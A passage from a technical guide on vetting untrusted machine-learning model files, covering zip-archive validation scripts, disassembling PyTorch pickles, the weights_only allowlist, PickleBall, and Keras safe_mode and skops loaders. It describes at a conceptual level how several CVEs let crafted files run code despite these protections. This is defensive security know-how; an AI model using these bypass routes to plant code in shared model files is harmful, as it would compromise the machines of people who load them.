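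If the member still has an uncompressed size of 4,000,000 bytes but a compressed size of only 3,900, the ratio is about 1,000 to 1. Deflate, the usual compression method in zip archives, achieves that only with extremely repetitive data, such as a long run of zeros. Trained weights look almost random and hardly compress, so the member can't contain a normal trained tensor. `torch.save` also wouldn't have compressed it.

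A zip bomb uses compression to exhaust the recipient's disk or memory. Deflate can compress data by at most about 1,032 to 1, so if each member has its own data, a 10 MB archive unpacks to no more than about 10 GB. Larson describes 10 MB bombs that unpack to hundreds of terabytes, a ratio of at least ten million to one. Their central directories list the same compressed data many times as separate members. Checking that members don't overlap stops these bombs, and limiting the total uncompressed size stops both these and simpler bombs without overlapping members.

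PyPI rejects packages that expand to more than 50 times their compressed size. This is a reasonable upper limit for compressed model formats, but far too high for a file from `torch.save`, whose members must total less than the size of the archive.

### The checks in order

The first three checks below largely follow PyPI's rules. The checksums come last because testing them means decompressing every member, which is unsafe until the size checks have ruled out a zip bomb.

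1. The file contains one archive and nothing else. The first local header is at the first byte, the end record finishes at the last byte, and no gap between members is large enough for a member that the directory doesn't list.
2. The local header and the directory entry of each member agree on its name, flags, compression method, sizes and checksum.
3. No two members have the same name. Names that differ only in capital letters count as the same, because many computers treat them as one file.
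4. No name is an absolute path or leads to a parent folder.
5. Every member is an ordinary file or folder, not a link.
6. The archive contains only the members expected for its format. For PyTorch these are `data.pkl`, `byteorder`, `version` and the numbered files in `data`, all inside one top folder. Recent versions add a few small records whose names start with a dot, such as `.format_version`. The recipient can get an exact list by saving a small model with the same version of PyTorch.
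7. The number of members, their total size and the compression ratio are within limits that suit the model.
8. All checksums are correct.

The sixth check can reveal that a file is in a different format from the one it appears to be in. A folder called `code`, for example, indicates TorchScript, which PyTorch uses to store a model as a program. In 2024 JFrog showed that such a program could overwrite files its author had chosen when the user ran the model, even if the user had loaded it with `weights_only=True`.

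This Python script carries out most of the checks for a file from `torch.save`:

```python
import stat, struct, sys, zipfile

MAX_MEMBERS, MAX_RATIO = 10_000, 1

def need(ok, problem):
    if not ok:
        sys.exit("refuse: " + problem)

with open(sys.argv[1], "rb") as f, zipfile.ZipFile(f) as z:
    members = sorted(z.infolist(), key=lambda m: m.header_offset)
    need(0 < len(members) <= MAX_MEMBERS, "number of members")
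    need(members[0].header_offset == 0, "bytes before the archive")
    size = f.seek(0, 2)
    f.seek(size - 22)
    end = f.read(22)
    need(end[:4] == b"PK\x05\x06" and end[20:] == b"\0\0",
         "bytes after the archive")
    names = {m.orig_filename.casefold() for m in members}
    need(len(names) == len(members), "duplicate names")
    total = sum(m.file_size for m in members)
    need(total <= MAX_RATIO * size, "uncompressed size")

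    starts = [m.header_offset for m in members] + [z.start_dir]
    for m, next_start in zip(members, starts[1:]):
        name = m.orig_filename
        parts = name.split("/")
        need(parts[0] and ".." not in parts
             and not set(name) & set("\\:~$\0"), "unsafe path")
        kind = stat.S_IFMT(m.external_attr >> 16)
        need(kind in (0, stat.S_IFREG, stat.S_IFDIR), "link")
        f.seek(m.header_offset)
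        h = struct.unpack("<4s5H3I2H", f.read(30))
        data_end = f.seek(h[9] + h[10] + m.compress_size, 1)
        need(0 <= next_start - data_end <= 24, "gap or overlap")
        crc = h[6]
        if m.flag_bits & 8:  # the checksum follows the data
            crc = struct.unpack("<4sI", f.read(8))[1]
        need((h[2], h[3], crc) == (m.flag_bits, m.compress_type, m.CRC),
             "headers disagree")
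        print(m.file_size, repr(name))
    need(z.testzip() is None, "name or checksum")
```

The script prints the members and their sizes so the recipient can compare them with the expected list. The last line reads every member, which tests the checksums and compares the names in the local headers with those in the directory. The script does not compare the sizes in the local headers, because ZIP64 may store them in a separate field. For a compressed format, the user has to raise `MAX_RATIO`.

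Any error counts as a refusal, including one raised by Python itself, such as when a member's flags mark it as encrypted. The script needs an up-to-date version of Python because older versions of `zipfile` do not check the position given in the ZIP64 locator (CVE-2025-8291), which allows the kind of disagreement the script is meant to exclude.

If a file fails, the recipient can ask the publisher to re-save the model with a current version of PyTorch and publish the new hash. Many repositories also offer the same weights in the safetensors format, which doesn't use a zip archive.

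## PyTorch archives: reading the pickle program inside

An archive from `torch.save` can pass every zip check and still run malicious code when loaded, because the pickle that would carry the code is a normal member of the archive. The pickle is a program that the recipient can read as text without running it, and for an ordinary set of weights it is short and repetitive. The layer with two inputs and one output again serves as the example, saved as a `state_dict`, PyTorch's name for a dictionary of labelled weights.

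### How the members fit together

If the sender saves the layer as `layer.pt`, the archive contains these main members:

```
layer/data.pkl     the pickle
layer/byteorder    the word "little" or "big"
layer/data/0       8 bytes: the two multipliers
layer/data/1       4 bytes: the bias
layer/version      a version number
```

The word in `byteorder` gives the order in which the sender's computer stores the bytes of a number. PyTorch added this member in version 2.1.0, so files saved by earlier versions lack it.

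The numbered files, called storages, contain only raw bytes. `data.pkl` supplies the names, number types and shapes. Several tensors can use the same storage, so it is normal for an archive to have fewer storages than tensors. In an example from PyTorch's manual, one tensor holds the numbers 1 to 9 and another holds the even numbers among them. The archive contains a single storage with nine numbers, and `data.pkl` describes the second tensor as four numbers, starting at the second position and taking every other one. The `data` folder may be missing, since PyTorch saves tensors from some devices as pickled NumPy arrays.

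### A pickle is a list of instructions

Python runs a pickle with a small interpreter, which *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the Pickle Machine. It uses a stack, a list whose values are added and removed only at one end, the top. Some instructions put a number or a piece of text on the stack. Others take values off, process them and put the result back. When the program stops, the value on top is the loaded object.

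The `pickletools` module, part of Python's standard library, translates the bytes of a pickle into named instructions without carrying them out. The first of these commands copies the pickle out of the archive, and the second prints it:

```
unzip -p layer.pt '*/data.pkl' > data.pkl
python -m pickletools data.pkl
```

Below is the first half of the output for the small layer. It leaves out the byte positions and the `BINPUT` instructions, which number a value so that a later `BINGET` can reuse it.

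```
PROTO          2
GLOBAL         'collections OrderedDict'
EMPTY_TUPLE
REDUCE
MARK
  BINUNICODE   'weight'
  GLOBAL       'torch._utils _rebuild_tensor_v2'
  MARK
    MARK
      BINUNICODE 'storage'
      GLOBAL     'torch FloatStorage'
      BINUNICODE '0'
      BINUNICODE 'cpu'
      BININT1    2
      TUPLE
    BINPERSID
    BININT1    0
    BININT1    1
    BININT1    2
    TUPLE2
    BININT1    2
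    BININT1    1
    TUPLE2
    NEWFALSE
    BINGET     0
    EMPTY_TUPLE
    REDUCE
    TUPLE
  REDUCE
```

The first line gives the version of the pickle format. `GLOBAL` then imports the class `OrderedDict` from the module `collections` and puts it on the stack. `EMPTY_TUPLE` adds an empty tuple of arguments. `REDUCE` takes both off the stack, calls the class with those arguments, and puts the result, an empty dictionary, back on the stack.

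The rest follows the same pattern with more arguments. The five values after the second inner `MARK` identify a storage: its type is `FloatStorage` (four bytes per number), its file is `data/0`, it belongs in the computer's main memory, and it has two elements. `BINPERSID` passes this description to the loader, which reads the file. The numbers that follow are the starting position (0), the shape (one row, two columns) and the steps between neighbouring elements. The final `REDUCE` has the same effect as this line of Python:

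```
_rebuild_tensor_v2(storage, 0, (1, 2), (2, 1), False, OrderedDict())
```

`False` means PyTorch should not track this tensor for training, and the empty dictionary can hold functions used during training. The second half of the program does the same for the bias, puts both tensors in the first dictionary and adds version information.

Loading a pickle runs it as a program, and its `GLOBAL` instruction accepts any name. The instructions that build a tensor can therefore also call `os.system`, which passes a command to the operating system. Python's designers allowed this so that programmers can choose how to rebuild a class's objects. The class's `__reduce__` method returns a function and its arguments, and the pickle records both. As *Beyond F1* (2026) notes, Python's documentation warns that unpickling untrusted data can run arbitrary code.

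The call happens during loading, so a program that loads a file and then checks whether the result is a dictionary of tensors has checked too late. A pickle can also set up a call that happens after loading. Kellas and colleagues consider attackers who use the `BUILD` instruction, which sets an object's attributes, to replace one of a model's methods with their own function, which runs when the user later calls the method. The import itself can also have effects, since Python runs a module's top-level code when it first imports the module.

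### Listing the imports

A real model has hundreds of tensors, so its disassembly runs to thousands of lines. But a pickle can't reach outside functions without importing them, which makes the list of imports the most useful summary. This script prints it:

```python
import pickletools, sys, zipfile

with zipfile.ZipFile(sys.argv[1]) as z:
    [member] = [n for n in z.namelist() if n.endswith("/data.pkl")]
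    program = z.read(member)

imports = set()
for op, arg, position in pickletools.genops(program):
    if op.name == "GLOBAL":
        imports.add(arg)
    elif op.name in ("STACK_GLOBAL", "INST", "EXT1", "EXT2", "EXT4"):
        sys.exit("refuse: unexpected import by " + op.name)

if position + 1 != len(program):
    sys.exit("refuse: data after the end of the program")
for name in sorted(imports):
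    print(repr(name))
```

For the small layer, it prints three names:

```
'collections OrderedDict'
'torch FloatStorage'
'torch._utils _rebuild_tensor_v2'
```

The script refuses other import instructions because `torch.save` doesn't produce them by default and they make the names harder to read. `STACK_GLOBAL`, for instance, takes the name from the stack, where earlier instructions may have put it indirectly. The script also refuses data after the final `STOP` instruction. The Pickle Machine ignores such data, but Kellas and colleagues describe a malicious model with several `STOP` instructions, where a second malicious pickle could load the part after the first `STOP`.

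Programs can also interpret the same malformed pickle differently, as with zip archives. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) examines such discrepancies between Python's pickle implementations. If the script ends with any error, the recipient should reject the file.

Comparing the list with the names a set of weights needs works better than searching it for names that look dangerous. Several malicious models in the collection of Kellas and colleagues used functions such as `numpy.load`, which looks normal in a model file but can load a second, hidden payload. Across 12 libraries whose models consist mainly of weights, the researchers saw only three to five different imports per library. Besides the three above, a harmless file may import other storage types, such as `HalfStorage` for two-byte numbers. In four libraries that save whole Python objects, the count was between 18 and 63, which makes it hard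 to judge from the names alone whether a file is safe.

PyTorch versions before 1.6.0 saved files as several pickles in a row followed by the tensor data, rather than as zip archives, so the script rejects these files. The easiest solution is to ask for a newly saved copy.

### What weights_only permits

With `weights_only=True`, `torch.load` replaces Python's Pickle Machine with its own restricted unpickler. When the unpickler reaches a `GLOBAL` instruction, it looks up the full name in a dictionary of approved functions and classes instead of importing it, and stops with an error if the name isn't there. It also checks most of the other instructions that could do harm. The table is based on the PyTorch 2.6.0 source code.

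| Instruction | Effect in an ordinary pickle | What `weights_only` permits |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL` | Imports a function or class | Names on the allowlist |
| `STACK_GLOBAL` | Imports a name taken from the stack | Nothing |
| `REDUCE` | Calls a function or class | Functions and classes on the allowlist |
| `NEWOBJ` | Creates an object without its usual setup | Classes on the allowlist |
| `BUILD` | Sets an object's attributes | Objects of classes on the allowlist |
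| `BINPERSID` | Fetches data from outside the pickle | Storages |
| `APPEND` | Adds a value to a list | Lists |
| `SETITEM` | Stores a value under a key | Any object (a mistake, corrected in 2.10.0) |

The default allowlist contains tensors and storages, the functions that rebuild them, and a few Python types such as `OrderedDict`, `set` and `complex`. *DITTO* (2026), which presents a scanner that uses this allowlist to recognise harmless behaviour, lists many of the entries. Most of those it lists are number types, from the common `float16` to one-bit unsigned integers.

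Users can extend the allowlist with `torch.serialization.add_safe_globals`, which adds functions or classes for the rest of the session, or with `safe_globals`, which adds them only for one block of code. Libraries can extend it too. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* documents a function that registers the classes of Megatron Core, a library for training large models. The allowlist in force may therefore be longer than PyTorch's default. `get_safe_globals()` shows the additions and `clear_safe_globals()` removes them. Four modules, including `os` and `sys`, remain blocked even if the user adds functions from them.

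The pickle can call any function on the list, with arguments that the sender of the file chooses. A function that opens whatever path it receives is therefore unsafe to add, even if it comes from a respected library.

PyTorch added the `weights_only` option in version 1.13 and has turned it on by default since 2.6, but the calling program can override the default, and some libraries do. Kellas and colleagues give the example of flair, a library for analysing text. Its models need functions that are not on PyTorch's list, so flair's own loading function turns `weights_only` off. Someone who loads one of these models as its documentation describes gets no protection and no warning from PyTorch.

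Recipients can prevent this with an environment variable, a setting that a program inherits from the system that starts it:

```
TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1 python my_program.py
```

Setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` overrides every call to `torch.load` in the program, including those inside libraries, but has no effect on a library that calls Python's `pickle` module directly. A variable with a similar name, `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, turns off weights-only loading wherever the program hasn't set it explicitly, so it is worth checking that this variable isn't set.

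### Two serious flaws in the restricted unpickler

In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that an attacker could run code through `torch.load` even with `weights_only=True`. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions up to 2.5.1 as affected. Ji'an Zhou, who discovered it, points out in the advisory text, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), that people use the setting because they know that loading without it is unsafe. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and made the setting the default.

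Zhou also found the second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which affected 2.6.0 and later versions as well. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), a malicious file could corrupt memory during a load with `weights_only=True` and potentially run code. The flaw had two causes.

The first was the `SETITEM` instruction and its plural form, `SETITEMS`. They are meant to store values in a dictionary, as in `d["bias"] = tensor`, but in Python the same square brackets can also write to positions inside other objects, such as a tensor. In the 2.6.0 source code, the unpickler checks that the target is a list before carrying out `APPEND`, but it carries out `SETITEM` without checking the target's type. An allowlist of names can't stop this, because the file doesn't need to import anything unusual.

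The other cause was a mismatch between a storage's declared size and its contents. The small layer's pickle declares two four-byte elements in `data/0`, and the member has the eight bytes this requires. If a file declares a thousand elements but supplies eight bytes, a loader that doesn't check the declaration may let the tensor extend into memory that belongs to something else. The recipient can compare the declared size in the disassembly with the actual size in the list of members, but for a model with hundreds of tensors, upgrading PyTorch is far easier, since version 2.10.0 fixed both causes.

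The common advice to use PyTorch 2.6 or later is therefore out of date. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page lists the PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 packages in two releases of that Linux distribution as vulnerable. Users who installed PyTorch through their operating system should check the version with `python -c "import torch; print(torch.__version__)"`.

The *Security Policy* supplied with PyTorch 2.6.0 calls `weights_only` "secure to our knowledge" but adds that it has a much larger attack surface than safetensors. The later flaw supports the second point. The restricted unpickler still interprets a program, and each instruction it supports needs its own correct check. One researcher found both flaws within a year, which suggests that few people have looked closely, and more flaws may follow. *ShadowPickle* (2026) also recommends checking that nothing has altered the Python environment in which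 the unpickler runs.

Even so, `weights_only` gives much better protection than Python's own unpickler. An attacker has to find a new flaw to get past the current version, but doesn't need one to attack through an ordinary pickle.

### How many models it refuses, and PickleBall

Pickle is still common on Hugging Face. Kellas and colleagues looked at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. At the last count, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained a pickle. Those with a pickle had over 2.1 billion downloads a month, but most of these downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, whose users may never use the pickle. Repositories with only pickles had over 400 million downloads a month. The researchers identified formats by file extension, so the shares are approximate.

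They then compared the imports in popular pickle-only repositories with PyTorch's default allowlist. Of 1,426 repositories, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one file that `weights_only` would refuse; the rest needed no exceptions to the allowlist. Only 36 functions and classes caused all the refusals, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

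The researchers built PickleBall to load more of the remaining files safely. It replaces the single allowlist with one for each type of model, on the principle that a harmless pickle should need only the functions and classes that rebuild that model. PickleBall works these out from the source code of the library that defines it:

1. It starts with the model's class. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that this method returns, both for import and for calling.
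2. If there is no such method, it permits the import of the class but no calls to functions. It also adds the class's subclasses to the list of classes to examine.
3. It adds the types of the values the class holds, such as the layers inside a model, and repeats the process until no new classes appear.
4. During loading, it enforces the two resulting lists. If the pickle imports something else, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object, which raises an error if anything tries to use it.

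The dummy objects matter because the source code doesn't always show everything that ends up in a file. Some training programs attach notes about the training run to the finished model. These notes may require extra classes, but the model doesn't use them to make predictions, so it works with dummies in their place.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious ones. Both PickleBall and `weights_only` stopped all 84. PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%) and `weights_only` loaded 157 (62.3%). A harmless model counted as loaded only if it gave the same result as when loaded without restrictions.

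| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by `weights_only` | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

The overall percentages depend heavily on this mix of libraries. PickleBall is useful for flair and PyAnnote, but it blocks most YOLO models. Many of these fail because the same class is named `yolov5.models.common.Conv` in the library and `models.common.Conv` in the file. Two MeloTTS models load but fail during prediction because the library then loads another pickle.

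The perfect score against malicious models is limited evidence, because none of those models was built to get around PickleBall. Scanners had already identified 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to evade scanners. PickleBall's lists also permit much more than the models use. For flair, it permits 1,186 imports although the models use 34, and 62 functions to call although they use six. The researchers do not rule out that an attacker might be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful, under either PickleBall or `weights_only`, but they know of no such attack.

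PickleBall typically adds under 2% to the loading time, and its code is public. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. It is better suited to an organisation that regularly loads models from one library than to someone with a single file to check.

### TorchScript, NumPy and joblib

PyTorch's *TorchScript serialization*, written for version 1.7, describes the layout of a TorchScript archive. The `code` folder holds the model's classes and methods as readable Python text, and `constants.pkl` holds tensors that this code uses. The loader unpickles `constants.pkl` and then `data.pkl`. Whenever `data.pkl` refers to one of the model's classes, the loader finds the matching file in `code` and compiles it.

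The recipient can read the code with `unzip -p`, which makes it easier to inspect than a pickle that only names functions defined elsewhere. However, the code may call PyTorch's built-in operations, and JFrog's attack used such operations to overwrite files. TorchScript's loader, `torch.jit.load`, has no `weights_only` setting. A TorchScript file from a stranger is therefore a program to run in isolation, even if its pickles look harmless.

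In a NumPy file, the text header of each array shows whether the data is a pickle, so the recipient can find out without loading the array. For a member called `weight.npy`, this command prints the start of the header:

```
unzip -p weights.npz weight.npy | head -c 128
```

A type such as `<f4` means four-byte numbers. `|O` means objects, which are stored as a pickle after the header. A table with several columns lists a type for each, and an `O` in any of them also means the data is a pickle. NumPy refuses to load pickles by default, but with `allow_pickle=True` it runs them without restrictions because it has no equivalent of PyTorch's allowlist. Model weights are numbers, so a weights file should not need this option.

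Joblib, which many people use to save scikit-learn models, is equally unrestricted and harder to inspect. To save memory, it writes the raw bytes of large arrays between the pickle's instructions. `pickletools` reads these bytes as instructions and produces an error or nonsense, so it cannot reliably list the imports. The recipient should ask for another format, such as skops.

### When weights_only refuses a file

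If the refusal comes with an error about an unsupported operand, the sender probably used a newer version of the pickle format, and saving the file again with PyTorch's default settings solves the problem. An error about an unsupported global means the file contains something besides plain weights. In both cases, the best remedy is a safetensors version from the same publisher or a new archive with only the `state_dict`.

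If the publisher can't supply one, this function lists every name in the pickle that is not on the allowlist, without running the pickle:

```python
from torch.serialization import get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint
print(get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint("model.pt"))
```

Suppose the result is `['argparse.Namespace']`. This class comes from Python's standard library and simply holds named values, and training programs often save their settings in it. The recipient can reasonably permit it for this one load:

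```python
import argparse, torch

with torch.serialization.safe_globals([argparse.Namespace]):
    checkpoint = torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=True)
```

A second error may follow, because the function reads the pickle without running it, so it misses types that are created only during loading. PyTorch's manual gives the example of NumPy's `Float32DType`, which describes four-byte numbers and is also reasonable to allow.

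Before permitting a name, the recipient should read its source code and be able to say what it does with any arguments a stranger might choose. Classes that only store values usually pass this test, but functions that open files, import modules or evaluate text as code fail it. So does `getattr`, which fetches any attribute of an object by name. Kellas and colleagues note that known attacks on restricted unpicklers become much less effective when the unpickler doesn't permit such lookups, and permitting `getattr` would allow them again. If the name belongs to a Python file that came with the model, the recipient has to import that file to permit the class, which already runs the stranger's code.

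This approach works for two or three names, but a file that stores a whole model may need dozens, and few people will read that much source code carefully. For old files of this kind, PyTorch's manual recommends `weights_only=False`. That makes sense for a user's own files, but the security policy forbids it for files from others. For those, it is better to use a policy generated by PickleBall, if it can produce one for the library. Otherwise, the recipient should do without the model, or open the file only on an isolated machine to extract its weights.

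## Keras and skops archives: configuration files that name code

Keras and skops archives describe the model in JSON, which can't call anything by itself. But their loaders turn names in the JSON into Python classes and functions, so the protection depends on which names the loader accepts. An attacker who can use any name has much the same power as one who writes a pickle, which imports functions and calls them.

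### Inside a `.keras` archive

For the layer with two inputs and one output, the archive contains `metadata.json`, `config.json` and `model.weights.h5`. According to Keras' *Whole model saving & loading*, these files stay unpacked in a folder by default when someone saves a model directly to Hugging Face. The zip checks then don't apply, but `config.json` needs the same inspection. This is a shortened version for the small layer:

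```json
{
  "module": "keras",
  "class_name": "Sequential",
  "config": {
    "layers": [
      {
        "module": "keras.layers",
        "class_name": "InputLayer",
        "config": {"batch_shape": [null, 2]},
        "registered_name": null
      },
      {
        "module": "keras.layers",
        "class_name": "Dense",
        "config": {
          "units": 1,
          "use_bias": true,
          "kernel_initializer": {
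            "module": "keras.initializers",
            "class_name": "GlorotUniform",
            "config": {"seed": null},
            "registered_name": null
          }
        },
        "registered_name": null
      }
    ]
  },
  "registered_name": null
}
```

`Sequential` is a model whose layers run one after another, and `Dense` is a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a bias. Every object has the same four keys, described in Keras' *Serialization utilities*. `module` and `class_name` identify a Python class, and `config` holds its settings. `registered_name` is for classes that the user's program has registered with Keras.

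The source code of Keras from before version 3.9 shows how the loader turned each of these entries into a live object:

1. If the user's program had registered a class under the `registered_name`, the loader used that class and ignored the module and class name.
2. Otherwise, if the module was `keras` or began with `keras.`, the loader looked for the full name among Keras's public names. `keras.layers` and `Dense` together led to the `Dense` class.
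3. If it found nothing there, it imported whatever module the file named and looked for the class name inside it.
4. It called the class's `from_config` method with the settings, which for `Dense` has the same effect as writing `Dense(units=1, use_bias=True, ...)`. If the name belonged to a function and not a class, the loader returned the function as it was.

The third step lets Keras find classes outside its public interface, but it also gave the file access to every module on the recipient's computer.

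A `.keras` file does not store the Python code for layers the sender wrote. Kovelamudi and Chollet explain that the recipient has to supply definitions of these custom layers before loading the file. In practice, this means running a Python file from the sender.

### Lambda layers and `safe_mode`

A Lambda layer contains a Python function, which may simply double every input. If the function has a name and belongs to a module, the configuration can refer to it by that name. It can't do this for an unnamed function, so Keras saves the function's bytecode as text in an entry with the class name `__lambda__`. According to Corgea, Keras loads the function by decoding the text and wrapping the bytecode in a new Python function. That function can do anything a Python program can, and it may run while the model is still loading.

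Keras 2.13 introduced `safe_mode` to stop this and turned it on by default. When the loader reaches a `__lambda__` entry in safe mode, it raises an error before decoding anything. As with PyTorch's `weights_only`, the error message includes instructions for turning the protection off if the user trusts the source.

According to the manual, `safe_mode` is meant to disallow "unsafe lambda deserialization" and doesn't isolate the model from the local Python environment. The original `safe_mode` therefore blocked only lambda entries and did not restrict which modules the loader could import.

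### Three ways past `safe_mode`

Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of Keras and skops by hand to look for weaknesses in their loaders. Until then, no CVE had covered `safe_mode` or the `.keras` format, which was only weak evidence of safety. In January 2025, for example, Keras's developers fixed a flaw without publishing an advisory. Keras had allowed pickles when reading weights from an `.npz` file, which it can use instead of HDF5. Someone had reported the problem to a bug-bounty platform almost a year earlier, apparently without success.

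The first new flaw, CVE-2025-1550, came from the unrestricted import. In place of a layer, a `config.json` could name a function from Python's standard library that starts other programs. The loader checked classes for a `from_config` method but accepted functions without further checks. The configuration also records each layer's inputs, which Keras uses to reconnect the layers. An attacker could use these records to pass arguments to the function, which then ran during loading. The attack needed no Lambda layer or bytecode, so `safe_mode` did not stop it. Version 3.9 limited imports to an allowlist of modules, most of them Keras's own.

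This allowlist approved whole Keras modules, which contain many functions that aren't layers, and a Lambda layer could still refer to one of these functions by name. Digregorio and colleagues made a model that called an internal Keras function to switch safe mode off and then used Keras's own loading function without the protection. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting keras package, versions [,3.11.0)* (2025) describes the same flaw, CVE-2025-9906, exploited through the public function that disables safe mode.

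Andrey Polkovnichenko of JFrog independently found that Keras's functions could also download files of the attacker's choice (CVE-2025-8747). OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) classifies that flaw as a bypass of the first fix. The developers responded by requiring anything the loader takes from an imported module to belong to `KerasSaveable`, the family of objects that Keras can save, and by blocking several utility functions by name. Version 3.11.0 fixes CVE-2025-9906. PyTorch's `weights_only` list was narrower from the start because it approves individual functions and classes rather than whole modules.

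An attacker needed none of these tricks for the old `.h5` format. When a user called `load_model` on an `.h5` file with `safe_mode=True`, Keras never passed the setting to the older code that reads such files. An ordinary Lambda layer could therefore run its code during loading, without a warning or an error. The manual did say that the setting applied only to the newer format. But in OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the finder reports asking several colleagues, all security researchers, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the manual.

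The flaw, CVE-2025-9905, affects Keras versions 3.0.0 to 3.11.2. The person who reported it suggested that Keras raise a clear error when `safe_mode` is used with an `.h5` file. Keras's developers went further by making `safe_mode` restrict Lambda layers in `.h5` files too, starting with version 3.11.3. The manual still describes the setting as applying only to the newer format, so users of a current version have more protection than documented.

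### Google's position and users' expectations

Before Keras's developers fixed the `.h5` flaw, Digregorio and colleagues reported it to Google's open-source security team, which coordinates such reports for projects connected with Google. The team marked it as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and explained that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", meaning that a way around safe mode would not automatically count as a vulnerability. Google's reviewers had changed their minds after the second finding, and the team now considered a truly safe mode of this kind hardly possible in Python. It said that it did not speak for the Keras team and referred the researchers to them.

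The two responses are compatible, because developers can close each known route without promising that there are no others. Google's position is the better guide for someone with an unknown file. Leaving `safe_mode` on makes sense because it blocks Lambda bytecode, but having it on is not a sufficient reason to load the file.

Google's team also conceded that `safe_mode` was "maybe a poor name". The survey by Digregorio and colleagues gives some idea of how people understand it. They showed the 53 respondents four short scripts and asked how comfortable they would feel running each one and what worried them, without mentioning that the study was about security.

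| Setting in the script | Mean comfort out of 10 | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Respondents reasonably felt safer with `safe_mode` on, because it removes a real danger. The drop from 44 worried respondents to 8 is harder to justify. Four of those 8 were security specialists, so only 4 of the 44 respondents from other fields still worried about code execution.

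Comfort also rose more for Keras than for PyTorch, although `weights_only` is the stricter setting. The researchers suggest that the settings' names may explain this. Another possible reason is that the PyTorch script required a separate model definition, which respondents may have seen as an extra risk.

A statistical test found that the differences within this group are unlikely to be due to chance. But the group is small and may not be representative of Keras users in general, and the researchers treat the results as indicative only.

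### Flaws since then

Later discoveries support Google's view. Most of them involve built-in layers that bring in code from elsewhere, and an allowlist of Keras's own classes lets those layers through.

`TorchModuleWrapper` places a PyTorch module inside a Keras model. To rebuild the module, Keras called `torch.load` with `weights_only` turned off, so a model file could carry a pickle even though the format does not otherwise use them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-368* (2026) rates the resulting flaw at 9.8 out of 10 and confirms that it worked with safe mode on. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) demonstrates the flaw with Keras using JAX instead of PyTorch for its calculations, so users who had not chosen PyTorch were not necessarily safe. Keras's developers published a fix on 13 August 2025, but the public announcement followed only on 17 October, so anyone who waited for it before upgrading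 would have stayed exposed for two more months.

`TFSMLayer` loads a TensorFlow SavedModel from outside the archive, so a recipient could read every member of the `.keras` file without seeing the graph that the layer would run. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), Keras loaded that model even in safe mode, and the attacker's code then ran at inference. Safe mode now blocks the layer, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2*.

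The other two flaws affected programs that rebuild or copy individual layers without `load_model`. `load_model` sets `safe_mode` on or off, but functions such as `keras.models.clone_model` could leave it unset, which Keras treated as off. OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) covers this mistake for Lambda layers, and OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) covers a similar one for `TorchModuleWrapper`. Corgea's comparison of the source code shows that since version 3.15.0, the Lambda check is on unless the program explicitly turns it off.

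| CVE | Layer | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-49655 | `TorchModuleWrapper` | 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 | 3.11.3 |
| CVE-2026-1462 | `TFSMLayer` | 3.13.0 | 3.13.2 |
| CVE-2026-12481 | `Lambda` | 3.14.0 and 3.14.1 | 3.15.0 |
| CVE-2026-12484 | `TorchModuleWrapper` | Up to 3.12.2, and 3.13.0 to 3.14.1 | 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 |

The advisory for the last flaw names 3.15.0 as vulnerable in its description but as the fix in its version list. Users should install the newest release and avoid passing a stranger's configuration directly to `from_config`. Newer releases also contain other improvements, such as the stricter checks on paths inside archives and on old `.h5` files listed in NewReleases' *github keras-team/keras v3.12.2*.

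Many installations are older than these fixes. The statistics on pepy.tech's *keras* page from August 2026 show version 3.10.0 with 26.0% of the previous quarter's downloads, ahead of 3.15.1 with 22.9%. Version 3.10.0 still has the flaws that let a file switch safe mode off and that ignore the setting for `.h5` files. Automated systems account for some of these downloads, so the figures don't give the share of people using each version. This command shows which version a computer has:

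```
python -c "import keras; print(keras.__version__)"
```

### The skops list of untrusted types

A `.skops` archive describes a scikit-learn model in a file called `schema.json`. Each entry, or node, gives a module and a class, as in Keras. It also names a loader, which is the part of skops that will rebuild the object. A simplified node looks like this:

```
{
  "__module__": "sklearn.linear_model._logistic",
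  "__class__": "LogisticRegression",
  "__loader__": "ObjectNode",
  "content": ...
}
```

Skops involves the user in the decision. The function `get_untrusted_types` lists the types in the file that skops does not trust by default. The user looks them up and passes the acceptable ones to the loader:

```python
import skops.io as sio

print(sio.get_untrusted_types(file="model.skops"))
reviewed = []  # add only the names that passed the review
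model = sio.load("model.skops", trusted=reviewed)
```

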